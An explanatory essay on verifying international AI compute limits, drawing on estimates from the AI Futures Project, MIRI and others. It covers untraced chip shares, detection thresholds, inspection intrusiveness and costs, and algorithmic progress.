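The few published estimates of how much compute inspectors would miss come mostly from the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untraced. The interview with Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. A supplement to Plan A, quoted by a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the agreement. It estimates that this effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for later detection.

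Even these small shares amount to large numbers of chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a world stock of 100 million by December 2027.

| Share missed | If the stock is 20 million | If the stock is 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10 days | 2 days |
| 1% | 14 days | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 145 days | 29 days |
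| 0.01% | 4 years | 290 days |

*Time in which the missed chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP if they all worked together.*

To keep such a run from finishing within a year, inspectors could miss no more than 0.04% of a stock of 20 million chips, or 0.008% of 100 million. None of the estimates comes close to that. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

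The share matters in Plan A because the plan has a different goal. It allows monitored projects to train larger models than a secret project could, so a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP need not be a disaster. The two governments instead fear that a secret project could reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take over a decade with 1.5% of the compute.

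A rough calculation shows that a decade is plausible only if the agreement slows algorithmic progress a great deal. If the explosion needs as much compute as all the monitored chips supply at the start, it needs about 66 times what the secret project has. With no new chips, the project would close that gap in 3.8 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and in about ten years if they improve 1.5-fold a year. The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model, but says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

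### How low does the threshold have to be?

People who doubt that international compute limits can work argue that a threshold low enough to be safe would eventually cover ordinary users' computers, and that enforcing it would require intrusive inspections. Others reply that dangerous AI comes from large clusters, which are easy to see.

The best evidence for doubting that a compute limit can work is the trend in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but accepts that countries that distrust each other can't reach agreements once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, though he doesn't estimate when. He wants governments to restrict the spread of AI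 research instead of relying on limits on data centres. Existing research supports his concern to some extent. By Barnett's count, about half of past algorithmic innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which is half the number the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

There is also evidence that effective inspection would be intrusive. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only totals, such as the FLOP used for a model or the share of compute used for training, would not expose a secret project, so inspectors would have to look more closely at what the chips do. The MIRI draft provides for access to training code and data, and for interviews and intelligence work to check that researchers aren't working on forbidden topics. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research. These rules would severely restrict AI researchers,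 but someone with a gaming computer would hardly notice them, at least at first.

Supporters of focusing on large clusters can point to where the chips are now. If about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres, inspectors can cover nearly all of it without entering homes or small offices. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This evidence is much weaker for sites that inspectors don't know of than for declared ones.

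Monitoring large sites also looks cheap. The interview with Kokotajlo gives estimates of less than $10 billion for the initial equipment and perhaps 0.1 to 1% in added cost for a new data centre. Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, according to a guess in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in less than two months. The article treats separately the danger that enforcement expands government power, as drug bans led to police raids without warning. That danger is harder to estimate, and it grows if inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters.

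A commenter under AI Futures Project's post doubts that small laboratories will find a way to do without large clusters, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale. This is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. Barnett and Scher similarly judge that rivals can see each other's projects well while training takes many thousands of chips, but they add that this could change.

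Most of the disagreement comes from how long the agreement has to last. Plan A is meant to achieve its aims within a decade or two, before small amounts of hardware become dangerous. MIRI's draft might have to last for decades, so it can't depend on dangerous AI still requiring large clusters. Another contributor to *AI 2040* would let algorithms progress but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That would require algorithms to progress slowly when compute is scarce, which nobody has observed on a world scale.

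How fast algorithms improve determines when a low threshold starts to affect ordinary users. To keep giving the protection that 16 H100s gives today, MIRI's limit would have to fall to a single H100 (about $30,000 in 2025) after two and a half years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or after almost seven years if they improve 1.5-fold a year.
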